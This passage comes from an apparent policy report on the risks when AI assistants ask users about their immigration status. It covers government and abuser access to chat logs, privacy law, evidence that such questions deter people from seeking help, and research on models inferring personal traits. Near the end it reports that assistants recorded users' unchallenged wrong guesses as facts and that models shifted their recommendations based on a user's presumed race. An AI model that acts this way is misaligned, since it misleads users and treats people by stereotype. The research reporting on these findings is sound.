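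OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction in its policy on government requests. A subpoena can get the Houston user's name, email address and payment information, but OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over the words "I have no papers". xAI is less clear. As Pfefferkorn points out, it asks for "appropriate legal process" and gives a subpoena as one example.

The immigration warrants that Houston police find in their database would not be enough to obtain a chat, because ICE issues them itself and they authorise arrests, not searches. ICE would have to persuade a judge that the chat was evidence of a crime. Overstaying a visa is normally a civil violation, but crossing the border without permission is a misdemeanour, and returning without permission after a deportation can be a felony. So in principle, the law gives more protection to the chat of a user who overstayed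 a visa than to that of a user who returned after being deported.

While preparing a case, investigators can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, so that they don't lose the record if the user deletes it. OpenAI may also disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. That exception is more likely to apply to a message about a violent partner than to most chats, though OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

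AI companies sometimes report users to the police. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports on a Florida woman who faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's systems flagged her Claude chats for human review and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude as a diary without knowing that staff could read it. The article also cites a DuckDuckGo survey in which 75% of respondents did not know that law enforcement could subpoena their chats. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, but even a much lower figure would mean that many users disclose their status without knowing who might later read it.

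### What the government has asked for so far

Homeland Security Investigations obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025. Its agents were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies. The agents gave that text to OpenAI, which found the account and sent back a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

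Heise's *Precedent* notes that Homeland Security Investigations is a unit of ICE, so part of ICE has already obtained ChatGPT records, though in a criminal case unrelated to anyone's immigration status. The case also showed that OpenAI can find an account from the text of a prompt. An agency might one day seek the accounts of everyone who had typed "I have no papers", using what Pfefferkorn would call a "reverse prompt warrant". Pfefferkorn considers such searches constitutionally doubtful because they include people whom nobody suspects. OpenAI's policy should rule them out, since it requires a request to identify accounts unambiguously, but it is unknown whether the company would go to court to resist one.

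The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made much freer use of administrative subpoenas, which it issues without a judge. In letters to TikTok, Apple, Reddit, Amazon and X, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the department was using powers meant for immigration and customs investigations to identify people who criticised or monitored its enforcement. They said it often withdrew the subpoenas when someone challenged them in court. The letters come from the department's political opponents and concern social media accounts, not AI chats. With such a subpoena to OpenAI, DHS could learn who held an account but not what they had typed. Unless the law forbade notice, OpenAI would tell the user before disclosing anything, and the user could then try to challenge the subpoena.

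Government requests to AI companies are few but growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 requests for content and 620 for account details in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 224 in the previous six months, when OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. OpenAI also received between zero and 249 national security demands, which the government allows it to report only as a range. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the chance that the government will request any one person's chats is tiny. The figures do not show how many requests came from immigration authorities.

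As of early December 2026, no published case shows immigration officers using an AI chat log to find, detain or deport someone. Prosecutors have cited chats in murder and arson cases, according to Levenson's (2026) *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because investigators don't present everything they collect and courts can keep warrants sealed. An immigration case could have gone unnoticed, especially because most deportation files are not public.

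ICE also has less need of chats than a murder investigator does. It already relies on the database that police officers check. It also buys data and analysis from AT&T, according to an internal document reported in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026). The information ICE usually lacks is a person's current location, and reading their conversations with an AI assistant would be a slow way to find it. This could change if AI companies began to store immigration status in an easily searchable form.

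### Telling a chatbot and telling a lawyer

If the Houston user told an immigration lawyer "I have no papers", attorney-client privilege would normally stop the government from forcing either of them to reveal the conversation. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. Heppner had written to Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and the FBI found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

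Judge Rakoff held that the chats were not confidential, so they were not privileged. He also refused to treat them as "work product", a separate protection for material prepared for a legal case, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner was using the consumer version. In a footnote quoted in Common Dreams' *When Thought Becomes Record in the Age of AI*, the judge added that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

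In *Heppner*, the judge applied ordinary privilege rules to particular facts. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore says some commentators overstated the ruling when they concluded that using AI for a legal matter automatically destroys privilege. Other judges do not have to follow a district court's decision, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work product that someone had prepared with AI.

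The Houston user has no lawyer yet, so they have no attorney-client privilege to lose. The ruling matters more once they find a lawyer. Someone who speaks little English might ask Claude to translate a letter from their lawyer that discusses how they entered the country. Under Rakoff's footnote, a court could decide that they had given up the right to keep that part of the letter private.

### Someone else with the phone

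The FBI took Heppner's chats from his home, and Missouri police found a vandalism suspect's ChatGPT questions by searching his phone with his permission. Neither search required anything from the AI company. A violent partner who knows the passcode or shares the account can also read the chats, and in the Houston user's case he is more likely to read them than any government agency is.

An abuser who reads the chat may already know the user's immigration status. If he does, the danger is in the user's question about calling the police, which could provoke him before the user has a safe place to go. If he doesn't, the disclosure gives him a new way to threaten the user and a screenshot to send to ICE. Memory features could save him from scrolling through months of chats, since he could ask Gemini "What do you know about me?" to see its summary of the user, or ask ChatGPT a similar question.

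Deleting a chat protects the user better from the partner than from the government. The chat disappears from the account immediately, though the company may keep a copy for another 30 days. A temporary chat stays out of the history unless the user saves it. Neither helps if the partner monitors the phone itself, for instance with software that captures the screen.

He could also try to get the chats through a court in a divorce or custody dispute. OpenAI accepts requests from private litigants and notifies users first where it can (OpenAI, 2026), but the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies to give litigants the content of messages without the user's consent. His lawyer would more likely ask the judge to order the user to hand over relevant chats. The judge could refuse, or limit who may see them.

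Border officers might also read a user's chats, mainly if the user travels. US Customs and Border Protection searches some travellers' phones on arrival without a warrant. Its 2018 directive told officers to look only at what was on the device, which would exclude chats stored only on a company's servers. An officer could still see anything the app had saved on the phone, or a screenshot in the photo library. A visa holder or permanent resident returning from a trip has more to fear from these searches than the undocumented Houston user, who is unlikely to leave the country and try to come back.

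### Laws on sensitive data

Several American states give immigration status special legal protection. AB 947, a 2023 California law, added citizenship and immigration status to the state's list of "sensitive personal information". Californians can tell a company to use such information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. However, this right does not apply if the company is not collecting the information to infer characteristics about the person.

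Texas's Data Privacy and Security Act, which took effect in July 2024, goes further by requiring companies to get a person's consent before they process data that reveals citizenship or immigration status. Virginia and Connecticut have similar rules. In Texas, accepting broad terms of service does not count as consent. It is less clear whether a user consents by typing their status in answer to an assistant's question, and if so, whether that consent covers only the reply or also memory and training. An assistant that asks directly therefore has some legal reason to explain what will happen to the answer. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the Houston user could not sue a company for breaking it.

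The GDPR protects immigration status as ordinary personal data. A company needs a legal basis to process it, should collect no more than it needs, and must generally let people see and delete what it holds. Stricter rules for special categories of data cover health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few others, but not immigration status. In practice, the stricter rules often still cover some of what a person types, because someone explaining why they applied for asylum will usually mention their religion, politics, ethnicity or sexuality.

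These laws restrict what companies may do with a user's status. They do not stop a company from complying with a valid warrant, and the state laws do not bind ICE.

### Does the question already give the answer away?

A sceptic could say that not asking may protect little, because somebody who writes in Spanish from Houston to ask what happens if they call the police has already hinted at their status.

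Some questions already reveal the user's immigration status. "Can I renew my DACA?" practically states it, and "I overstayed my visa" does so directly. Asking those users to confirm it would add little to the record. The Houston question is much less revealing. A citizen might send it because they fear losing custody of their children, because their mother is undocumented, or because the partner has threatened to lie to the officers. Many Spanish speakers in Houston are citizens, and the message does not mention immigration.

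Stating an immigration status matters more if the chat becomes evidence. In a deportation case, the government must first prove that the person is a foreign national. A person accused of entering without permission must then show that they are in the country lawfully. The statement "I was born in Honduras and I have no papers" could help the government on both points, while a question about the police proves neither. The statement could even count against someone who is wrong about their status, such as a person who became a citizen as a child without knowing it. They might have to spend time and money disproving what they wrote.

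An explicit statement is also easier to find. Anyone with access to a large set of chats can search for "undocumented" or "sin papeles", whereas someone has to interpret a suggestive question. But AI has made that interpretation cheap. Garimella labelled 12,112 memories on nine separate points for less than $10. An agency or company could have a model flag users who are probably undocumented, and the Houston user might well be among them. The list would be made up of guesses, though, and would include many citizens.

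AI companies do not appear to keep reliable records of users' nationality. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying this was the only way to comply (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, 2026). If assistants routinely asked about immigration status and saved the answers in memory, they would gradually build the kind of record Anthropic seems to have lacked.

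Users can often reword a revealing question so that it reveals less. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions so that a reader could not link the sensitive details to the user. This worked for more than 94% of the reworded questions, which stayed close to the originals in meaning. The Houston user could ask "What happens when someone in Houston reports a violent partner?" and get nearly the same answer. But a question with a similar meaning may not get equally good advice, and the assistant would no longer know that the user may be in danger now.

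An assistant that infers a user's immigration status can also leave a record of it. If it decides that the user is undocumented and writes "Since you don't have papers", those words are saved in the chat along with the user's own, and a warrant for content would cover both. Google collects the model's "thinking steps", so its records might include Gemini's guess even if the user never saw it. The user has no chance to withhold a guess, although it is weaker evidence than an admission.

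A conditional answer covers every status that matters, so it adds nothing to the chat about the user's own status. Asking about the deciding fact adds a little information. If the Houston user replies that their husband is a citizen, a reader might suspect that the user is asking about the VAWA self-petition and is not a citizen, but the chat still wouldn't state that the user is undocumented.

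## Does being asked about status put people off seeking help?

Some users may close the chat instead of answering when an assistant asks about their immigration status. Most of the evidence on how people react to the question comes from police forces, hospitals and the US Census Bureau. In surveys, many immigrants say the question would keep them away. When researchers have measured what people do, the effect is usually smaller, and it is largest among people with the least secure status.

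### Police

*Insecure Communities* (Theodore, 2013) reports the best-known figures, from a telephone survey of 2,004 randomly selected Latinos in the counties that contain Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Of these, 44% said they would be less likely to contact the police if they were victims of a crime, because they feared questions about immigration status. The figure was 70% among undocumented Latinos, according to NBC Los Angeles, and almost 30% among Latinos born in the United States, according to a newspaper opinion piece that NDLON, a day labourers' network, reposted. The US-born respondents are citizens, but the fear they described included questions about people they know.

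The survey covers the Houston user's county and almost exactly their situation, but it has limits. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and "less likely" could mean anything from hesitating briefly to never calling. The survey statement also combined an intention with a reason, so someone who distrusts the police on other grounds might have agreed with it. PolicyLink, the nonprofit think tank that sponsored the report, has an interest in the subject. The interviews took place long before the present wave of enforcement, which could have made the fear more common or more specific.

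Where people live seems to matter. *Immigration Enforcement, the Racialization of Legal Status, and Perceptions of the Police* draws on a 2012 random survey of more than 2,000 Latinos in the same four cities. In Houston, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but not in Chicago, immigrants with legal status were less inclined to report to the police than Latinos born in the country. In Phoenix, the reluctance almost extended to US-born Latinos. In 2010, Arizona had passed a law requiring police to check the status of people they stopped and suspected of being undocumented. This suggests that people respond both to the question and to what they expect the police to do with the answer.

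*Police and immigration enforcement* compares surveys of Latino residents from 2002 and 2007, before and after a local controversy over immigration enforcement. Residents surveyed in 2007 said they were less likely to report crimes. They also found the police less helpful and felt less accepted in the community, so the study cannot separate fear of being asked about immigration status from a general loss of trust.

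### Hospitals that have to ask

Florida and Texas offer something closer to a test, because both states made hospitals ask patients about their status while letting them decline to answer. Florida's law, SB 1718, took effect in July 2023 and applies to hospitals that accept Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients can say that they are lawfully present, that they are not, or that they decline to answer. The hospital must tell them that the answer will not affect their care or lead to a report to the immigration authorities, according to KFF's *Potential Impacts of New Requirements in Florida and Texas for Hospitals* (2024). Texas hospitals have had to ask since November 2024 under an order from the governor, GA-46. They must also tell patients that the answer will not affect their care, but the order does not require them to say that it will not lead to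 a report to the immigration authorities. Texas hospitals ask whether the patient is a citizen or lawfully present, or is "undocumented and not lawfully present in the U.S.", according to the San Antonio Report.

Most hospital patients in Florida answered when asked about their immigration status. From June to December 2023, nearly 8% of people admitted to hospital and about 7% of those who visited an emergency room declined to answer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Texas to follow Florida law that has patients report immigration status*. Fewer than 1% said they were in the country unlawfully, although undocumented people make up about 4% of the state's population, according to Florida Policy Institute's *Florida’s Public Dashboard on Health Care Costs is Misleading* (2024). Part of the gap exists because undocumented people use hospitals less than others do, but some probably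 declined to answer or lied.

Nobody can work out how many of the patients who declined to answer were undocumented, because citizens declined too. InsuranceNewsNet's *Advocates* reports that one immigration lawyer was telling every patient to refuse, whatever their citizenship, so that refusing would not single anyone out. The figures also leave out anyone who stayed at home instead of seeking care.

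*Hesitation to Seek Healthcare Among Immigrants in a Restrictive State Context* tried to reach those people. This 2025 study surveyed 466 immigrants and adult children of immigrants in west central Florida between May and August 2024. The researchers asked whether SB 1718 had made them "think twice about going to a hospital" if they needed care. The share who said yes varied greatly by status:

| Status | Had thought twice about going to a hospital |
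|---|---|
| Undocumented | 92.5% |
| Visa, DACA, TPS or another temporary status | 67.5% |
| US citizen | 27.3% |
| Permanent resident | 24.2% |

Members of the research team wrote in The Conversation's *Survey* (2025) that expecting to be asked about their status had deterred even citizens. Their survey doesn't quite establish that, because its questions covered the whole law, which also invalidated some driver's licences and made more employers check workers' papers. People who reported hesitating may also still have sought help. The researchers recruited people in shops, a hair salon and a community centre, so the percentages describe the people they met and not all immigrants in Florida. Contrary to what many would expect, 68.5% of those who took the survey in English reported hesitating, compared with 38.8% of those who took it in Spanish.

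In *Restrictive immigration policy and self-reported health among policy-vulnerable adults*, Ekenze, Arena and colleagues (2026) compared the health of Hispanic and Black adults in Florida and in eight other southern states, before and after the law. Their main estimate changed so much with the statistical weighting that they drew no firm conclusion. They also had no data on anyone's immigration status.

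### Did patients stay away in Texas?

The Texas Tribune (2026) compared the first month of GA-46 with August 2025. Visits by patients who said they were undocumented fell by 32%, from about 30,000 to 20,345, while visits by patients legally in the country rose by 14%. The Tribune points out that the data cannot show whether some undocumented people stayed away or came but stopped answering the question. Hospitals must report how many patients decline to answer, but the state's year-end summary omits that number.

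That summary, *Executive Order GA-46 Fiscal Year 2025 Reported Data* (2026), gives another reason for caution. Its totals work out at about 31,000 visits in November 2024, 50,000 a month from December to February, 24,000 a month in the spring and 21,000 a month in the summer. The rise of more than 60% after November is hard to believe in a winter when a new president took office promising mass deportations, especially as the monthly cost of the visits rose by only about 8%. Some hospitals probably miscounted. If they miscounted in the second month of a new system, the figure for November, the first month, is an unreliable baseline too.

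Recorded hospital stays fell less than emergency visits. Discharges of undocumented patients held at 6,800 a month from November through the winter, then fell 19% to about 5,500 by the summer. Emergency visits fell 37% between November and the summer. People who need a hospital bed have less choice about going, so the difference fits the idea that some patients with milder problems stayed away. This is weak evidence, since the seasons and the reporting errors could also have produced the difference.

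Even if patients did stay away, the question may not have been the reason. In January 2025 the federal government lifted its limits on arrests at hospitals, which affected both states that ask about status and states that don't. Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues studied five hospitals in a Massachusetts health system that does not record immigration status (*Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, 2026). They used insurance records to identify patients more likely to be undocumented. Adult visits in this group fell by 11.2% in the 24 weeks after the change, from 16,666 to 14,799, and children's visits fell by 13.4%. Some patients may have left the area, but the decline shows that visits can fall without any question about status.

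Attendance has varied among Texas clinics that don't ask about immigration status. Dallas County's public health clinics saw far fewer families than usual for back-to-school vaccinations in 2025, the Tribune reports, and staff said patients wanted to know whether their details were helping ICE find them. A network of clinics in Austin that also doesn't ask was seeing record numbers. Its deputy chief executive said patients felt safe there because it doesn't ask, though the network had also added remote appointments that require no traceable information.

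Some patients still get care but avoid leaving a record of using public benefits. In 2018 the federal government announced plans to count the use of more public benefits against people applying for green cards. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* found that patients at Los Angeles safety-net hospitals made as many emergency visits as before, but those who were probably undocumented paid for visits themselves more often, including visits that a public programme might have covered in full.

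### The census experiment

Only the Census Bureau has run a large randomised experiment on the question. In 2018 the government planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and several studies predicted that many people would refuse to take part. *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024) reviews these forecasts. In one survey, among respondents willing to answer the census, 14.1% of Latinos and 5.5% of white people said they would not answer if it asked about citizenship. Another survey, of Mexican immigrants, found that undocumented people would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part.

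In the summer of 2019 the U.S. Census Bureau sent a test census to 480,000 randomly chosen addresses, half with a citizenship question and half without. The Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* gives response rates of 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Bureau did find significant drops in some places, including neighbourhoods where more than 49.1% of residents were Hispanic.

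Brown and Heggeness then linked the addresses to government records to find out who lived in each household, whether or not anyone had replied. They focused on households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number, many of whom are undocumented. Among these households, 27.5% responded when the citizenship question was left out, and the rate was about three percentage points lower when it was included, a relative drop of 11.14%. The relative drop was 5.7% for households with a non-citizen from Latin America who had a Social Security number, and 3.4% for households with a US-born Hispanic member.

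Some households avoided the question without refusing the whole form. Households with an ITIN holder were more likely to leave someone off the list of residents when the form asked about citizenship. On paper forms, 15.9% of these households left the citizenship question incomplete, compared with 2.8% of households where everyone was white, non-Hispanic and born in the country.

The citizenship question also led more people to abandon the online form after starting it. These break-offs rose by 53.6% overall, from a low base. The increase was significant even among households where everyone was white, non-Hispanic and US-born. It was largest, at 147.3%, in households with a naturalised citizen from outside Latin America.

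### Why forecasts, fears and behaviour differ

People are poor at predicting what they will do. Brown and Heggeness cite a study of the 2010 census in which respondents' stated plans did not reliably predict whether they later took part. Asking about a hypothetical form also focuses attention on the citizenship question, whereas a real form arrives among other post and takes a few minutes to fill in. Not every large estimate relies on stated intentions, though. Another study found that refusals rose by 20 to 40 percentage points when a long-running government labour survey added a citizenship question in 1994. That survey was much longer than a census form, which may have given people other reasons to refuse.

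National averages can also hide a strong effect on a small group. ITIN households made up about 2.4% of the test sample, so a three-point drop in their response rate lowers the national rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The surveys with the most alarming forecasts focused on groups like this one.

Many of the most fearful people would not have replied anyway. Even without the citizenship question, ITIN households responded at well under half the 70.4% rate of households whose members were all white and US-born. Some people may also have ignored the test because they had heard that the government planned to ask about citizenship, but Brown and Heggeness found little evidence of this in another census survey.

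The test also took place under unusual conditions. The Supreme Court ruled against the government's plan two weeks after the test began, and the government dropped the question soon after. According to NPR's *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019), bureau officials warned that public opinion at the time may have influenced the responses. Opponents might have campaigned for a boycott of the real census, but no one did so for the test.

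These explanations fit the hospital evidence too. Many of the 92.5% of undocumented Floridians who thought twice may have gone to the hospital anyway because they were in pain. This possibility and the census results make it unwise to treat Theodore's 70% as the share of undocumented users who would abandon a chat. An estimate near the census average of half a percentage point would be just as misleading, because the people who most need advice about status reacted most.

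### From an official to a chatbot

An assistant differs from a hospital or a police officer in ways that could make the question more or less off-putting. People in Florida knew about the hospital question before they left home, so it could stop them from going. Most users do not expect a chatbot to ask about their immigration status, so they will send their first message, though that could change if the practice became widely known. A user who is put off by the question can also leave much more easily than an emergency room patient, who still needs a doctor. The user can close the window and try a search engine, a relative or another chatbot.

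The census test suggests that the timing of the question may matter. People who opened a paper form could see the citizenship question at once, and response by post fell significantly. People online saw it only after they had begun, and more of them stopped partway through. A chatbot user is more like the online group, because they have already told the assistant something, perhaps that their partner hits them, before it asks about their immigration status.

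People may also be more open with an AI assistant because no person is listening. In 2014, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk about their symptoms with a virtual interviewer, telling some that a human was controlling it and others that it ran by itself. Those who believed they were talking to a computer worried less about the impression they made, and observers judged them more honest, according to CXM's *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*. People also tend to be more forthcoming about sensitive subjects in automated questionnaires than with a human interviewer, according to a literature review in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025).

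Studies with language models have found similar openness. Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) kept a diary with an AI health system and told it about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. One said they felt comfortable because it was "not an actual person". In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people who answered a follow-up survey were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on subjects such as money and crime. The numbers were small, though, and only six people in the second round preferred the AI.

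In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes three experiments by researchers at MIT and the University of Chicago on when people choose an AI over a person. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as credit card debt. Most wanted a human adviser if the debt came from medical bills, but an AI if it came from frivolous spending. In another, participants described an embarrassing problem of their own. They justified themselves 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

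These results are about shame. A person who overspent fears what the adviser will think, and an AI removes that fear because no human is judging them. An undocumented person, who may not be ashamed at all, fears what someone could do with the answer later, and a chatbot that stores the conversation does not remove that fear. Eric So, the MIT member of the team, similarly said that an AI loses its appeal if the client worries that a human will eventually see what they wrote. The experiments therefore support a fairly narrow prediction that a user may find it easier to disclose their status to an assistant than to an officer or a receptionist, provided they are not thinking about who else could read the chat.

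People can also be less forthcoming when they know they are talking to a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people exchanged personal messages with a partner whose replies came from a human or a language model. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI when they believed it was human. When they knew in advance that it was an AI, they felt less close and put less effort into their own answers, according to the University of Freiburg. PsyPost reports that a study of 22 people also found that they disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human. ChatGPT users know they are talking to an AI, so the Houston user might answer a question about status in two words and leave out the old deportation order, which matters more.

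Users may also answer too readily. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and the study confirmed that people tend to overshare in such interviews. When an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards, they disclosed less personal information. A lack of alarm is therefore not always a good sign, because a user who types "I have no papers" without hesitation may not have thought about the record it leaves.

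### Leaving, lying and answering uneasily

A company could measure how many users leave by having its assistant ask a random half of them about their immigration status and comparing how many in each half reply. It would still have to distinguish users who left out of fear from those who already had what they needed. The harm from leaving depends on what the user has already read. If the Houston user leaves before the assistant has mentioned 911 or a shelter, the question has done more harm than a slightly generic answer would have.

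Lying is harder to detect than refusing to answer, and may be worse. In the census test, forms that left out a relative still looked complete. A false answer in a Florida hospital doesn't affect treatment, because the law bars the answer from affecting care. But an assistant asks so that it can adjust its advice, so an undocumented user who claims to be a citizen will get advice meant for citizens. Refusing would have served them better, since the assistant could then have covered more than one status.

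Other users will tell the truth about their status but become guarded about everything else. Staff at the Dallas clinics noticed patients hesitating over routine personal details. A social workers' representative told the Tribune that his members cannot help clients who fear that a conversation will get them into trouble later. In a chat, a user might give their status but not mention their city, their injuries or the children in the house. The company would count the exchange as a success because the user answered the question about status.

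### Taking the question as a sign of danger

Asking about status can also discourage users from seeking help outside the chat. If an assistant responds to "What happens if I call the police?" by asking about immigration status, the user may reasonably conclude that the police will ask too, or that calling is dangerous for someone like them. They could stay in the chat, answer truthfully and still decide not to call 911. None of the figures on refusals or break-offs would include that user.

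Users may also feel they are under suspicion. An undocumented man in Florida had avoided medical care before he died. His daughter told WLRN (2023) that people go to a hospital for help and "don't want to feel interrogated". She wonders whether he would have lived if he had felt able to go.

Reassurance helps some patients but not others. A health worker in Florida took a call from a pregnant woman without legal status who was afraid she would lose the child if she gave birth in a hospital. After they talked, she went to the hospital. A worker at a primary care office, whom The Conversation calls Alex, told his patients they could refuse to answer, but saw many of them hesitate anyway. Patients could question both workers and come to trust them. An assistant would have to earn that trust in a sentence or two, so the wording matters.

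Some citizens will be offended by the question. The head of an Orlando clinic told the Associated Press that Florida's law was "just insulting" and demeaning to patients who live and work there. People who are used to being treated as outsiders may take it hardest. In the Florida survey, respondents rated how often they experienced disrespect, suspicion or other unfair treatment on a scale from one to four. Each extra point went with about six times the odds of hesitating to go to hospital, before the researchers adjusted for age, status and other differences. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a question some people find routine can feel like another slight to those who are often treated unfairly.

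If an assistant asked only users who wrote in Spanish or mentioned a foreign country, it would ask many citizens, who could fairly take the question as a judgment on their language or family. Asking everyone would avoid singling them out, but it would also annoy some people with no immigration worries, judging by the white, US-born households that abandoned the census form.

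## Can an assistant work out a user's status from context?

An assistant can often infer a lot about a user from ordinary messages, including where they live and sometimes where they were born. Nobody has shown that it can reliably tell who is undocumented, and simple arithmetic suggests that guesses based on language, place and fear of the police would often be wrong.

### Stated, guessed and remembered

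A user who writes "My visa ran out in March" has stated the relevant fact, so an assistant that explains the risks of overstaying doesn't need to infer anything. Other messages require only a small inference. If a user asks "Can my American husband sponsor me for a green card?", the assistant can tell from the meaning of the question that the user is almost certainly not a citizen, because a citizen would have no reason to ask.

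The Houston user's message does not imply that they are undocumented. The assistant could only guess this from generalizations about people who write in Spanish from Houston and worry about the police.

An assistant can also carry a status over from memory. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory, which holds pieces of what the user has said, from inference, which produces conclusions the user never stated. But if an assistant guesses in April that a user is undocumented and saves the guess, by June the note looks just like something the user said.

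Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, observed this in a simulation. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, and each user talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. In the later sessions, 38% of the replies from assistants with memory mentioned or assumed a detail that came only from an earlier session. Few of these details were wrong, but the simulated users corrected only 31% of the errors and let nearly all the rest pass. The assistant then recorded about two thirds of these unchallenged errors as facts about the user, although it had been told to record only what the user had said.

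Real people may behave similarly. In a pilot, eight participants left about 80% of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected, though the researchers did not record which of those assumptions were wrong.

### What models can infer from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right answer 85.5% of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they are in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

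The researchers had no access to the users' real details. They read the comments themselves and kept only the answers they were at least fairly sure of, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when the text contained enough evidence, not how well it would do on a random person. For place of birth, the attribute closest to immigration status, GPT-4 scored 92.7%, but on only 41 answers.

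Leaving out the obvious clues only partly hides a user's location. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy in identifying location fell from 86% to about 55%. A user who avoids mentioning Honduras could still reveal a connection to it by using a regional word.

More recent work has looked at clues that reveal much more together than separately. In an example from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrates, but never mentions having diabetes. The benchmark contains 5,000 messages built around such combinations. Its eight attributes include nationality but not immigration status. A long chat about tax numbers, cash wages and a fear of airports could reveal immigration status in the same way.

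The messages are artificial, though. When the researchers looked for natural examples in 200 congressional and court documents, they extracted 104 candidate combinations, but only 20 passed their quality check without further review. Real users may rarely give such a neat set of clues in one message.

Models also decline to state some inferences about users. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) had 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan ask it to list what they had told it and what it had inferred. GPT-5.2 Thinking offered an inference about personality for all 15 users but declined to offer one about place of origin for seven, more than for any other attribute. The study was small, and a guess that a model declines to state may still affect its later answers.

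An assistant with a voice mode could also hear how the user speaks. But *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that models that process speech make limited use of what a voice suggests about the speaker's age and gender, and mostly answer as they would if the same words were written. The results do not show how these models would respond to a foreign accent.

### Has anyone tested immigration status?

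No published study appears to have tested whether a model can tell an undocumented user from one with a visa or a green card. Kaneko and colleagues came closest by including citizenship among their 24 attributes. The possible answers were born in the United States, born abroad to American parents, naturalised, and not a citizen.

In one version of the simulation, a filter rejected messages in which users stated any of their attributes. The researchers then looked at sessions where the assistant had mentioned or assumed something about the user's citizenship, and checked what the model concluded from the whole record.

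| | Users who were not citizens | All other users |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to discuss their citizenship | 24% | 5% |
| Model was right when they had not declined | 23% | 94% |
| Model was right after they declined | 39% | 80% |

When users had not declined, the model missed more than three quarters of the non-citizens. It did very well on everyone else, probably because it usually treated users as born in the United States unless something strongly suggested otherwise. An assistant with the same habit would tend to give undocumented users advice meant for citizens.

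When a user declined to answer, the model's next guess moved towards "not a citizen", which made it right more often about non-citizens and wrong more often about citizens. A citizen who declines to answer could therefore be mislabelled. This is only a correlation, because a language model played the user and decided when to decline, and real people may choose differently.

The test has other limits. All the conversations were in English and covered everyday requests. The label "not a citizen" also groups a permanent resident of 30 years with someone who crossed the border last month, and telling those two people apart is harder than spotting a non-citizen.

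The gap in the research is partly due to a lack of attention. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that only 5.8% of published work on AI and privacy deals with inferring personal attributes indirectly. A proper test would also need messages from people whose status the researchers knew, and keeping a file of writing by people confirmed to be undocumented would be dangerous.

### How a presumed identity changes the answer

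A model can act on a guess about a user without stating it or being asked for it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven popular models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Some of the 120,000 requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation. The recommendations varied with the user's race whether it was stated or hinted at, though dialect alone had little effect.

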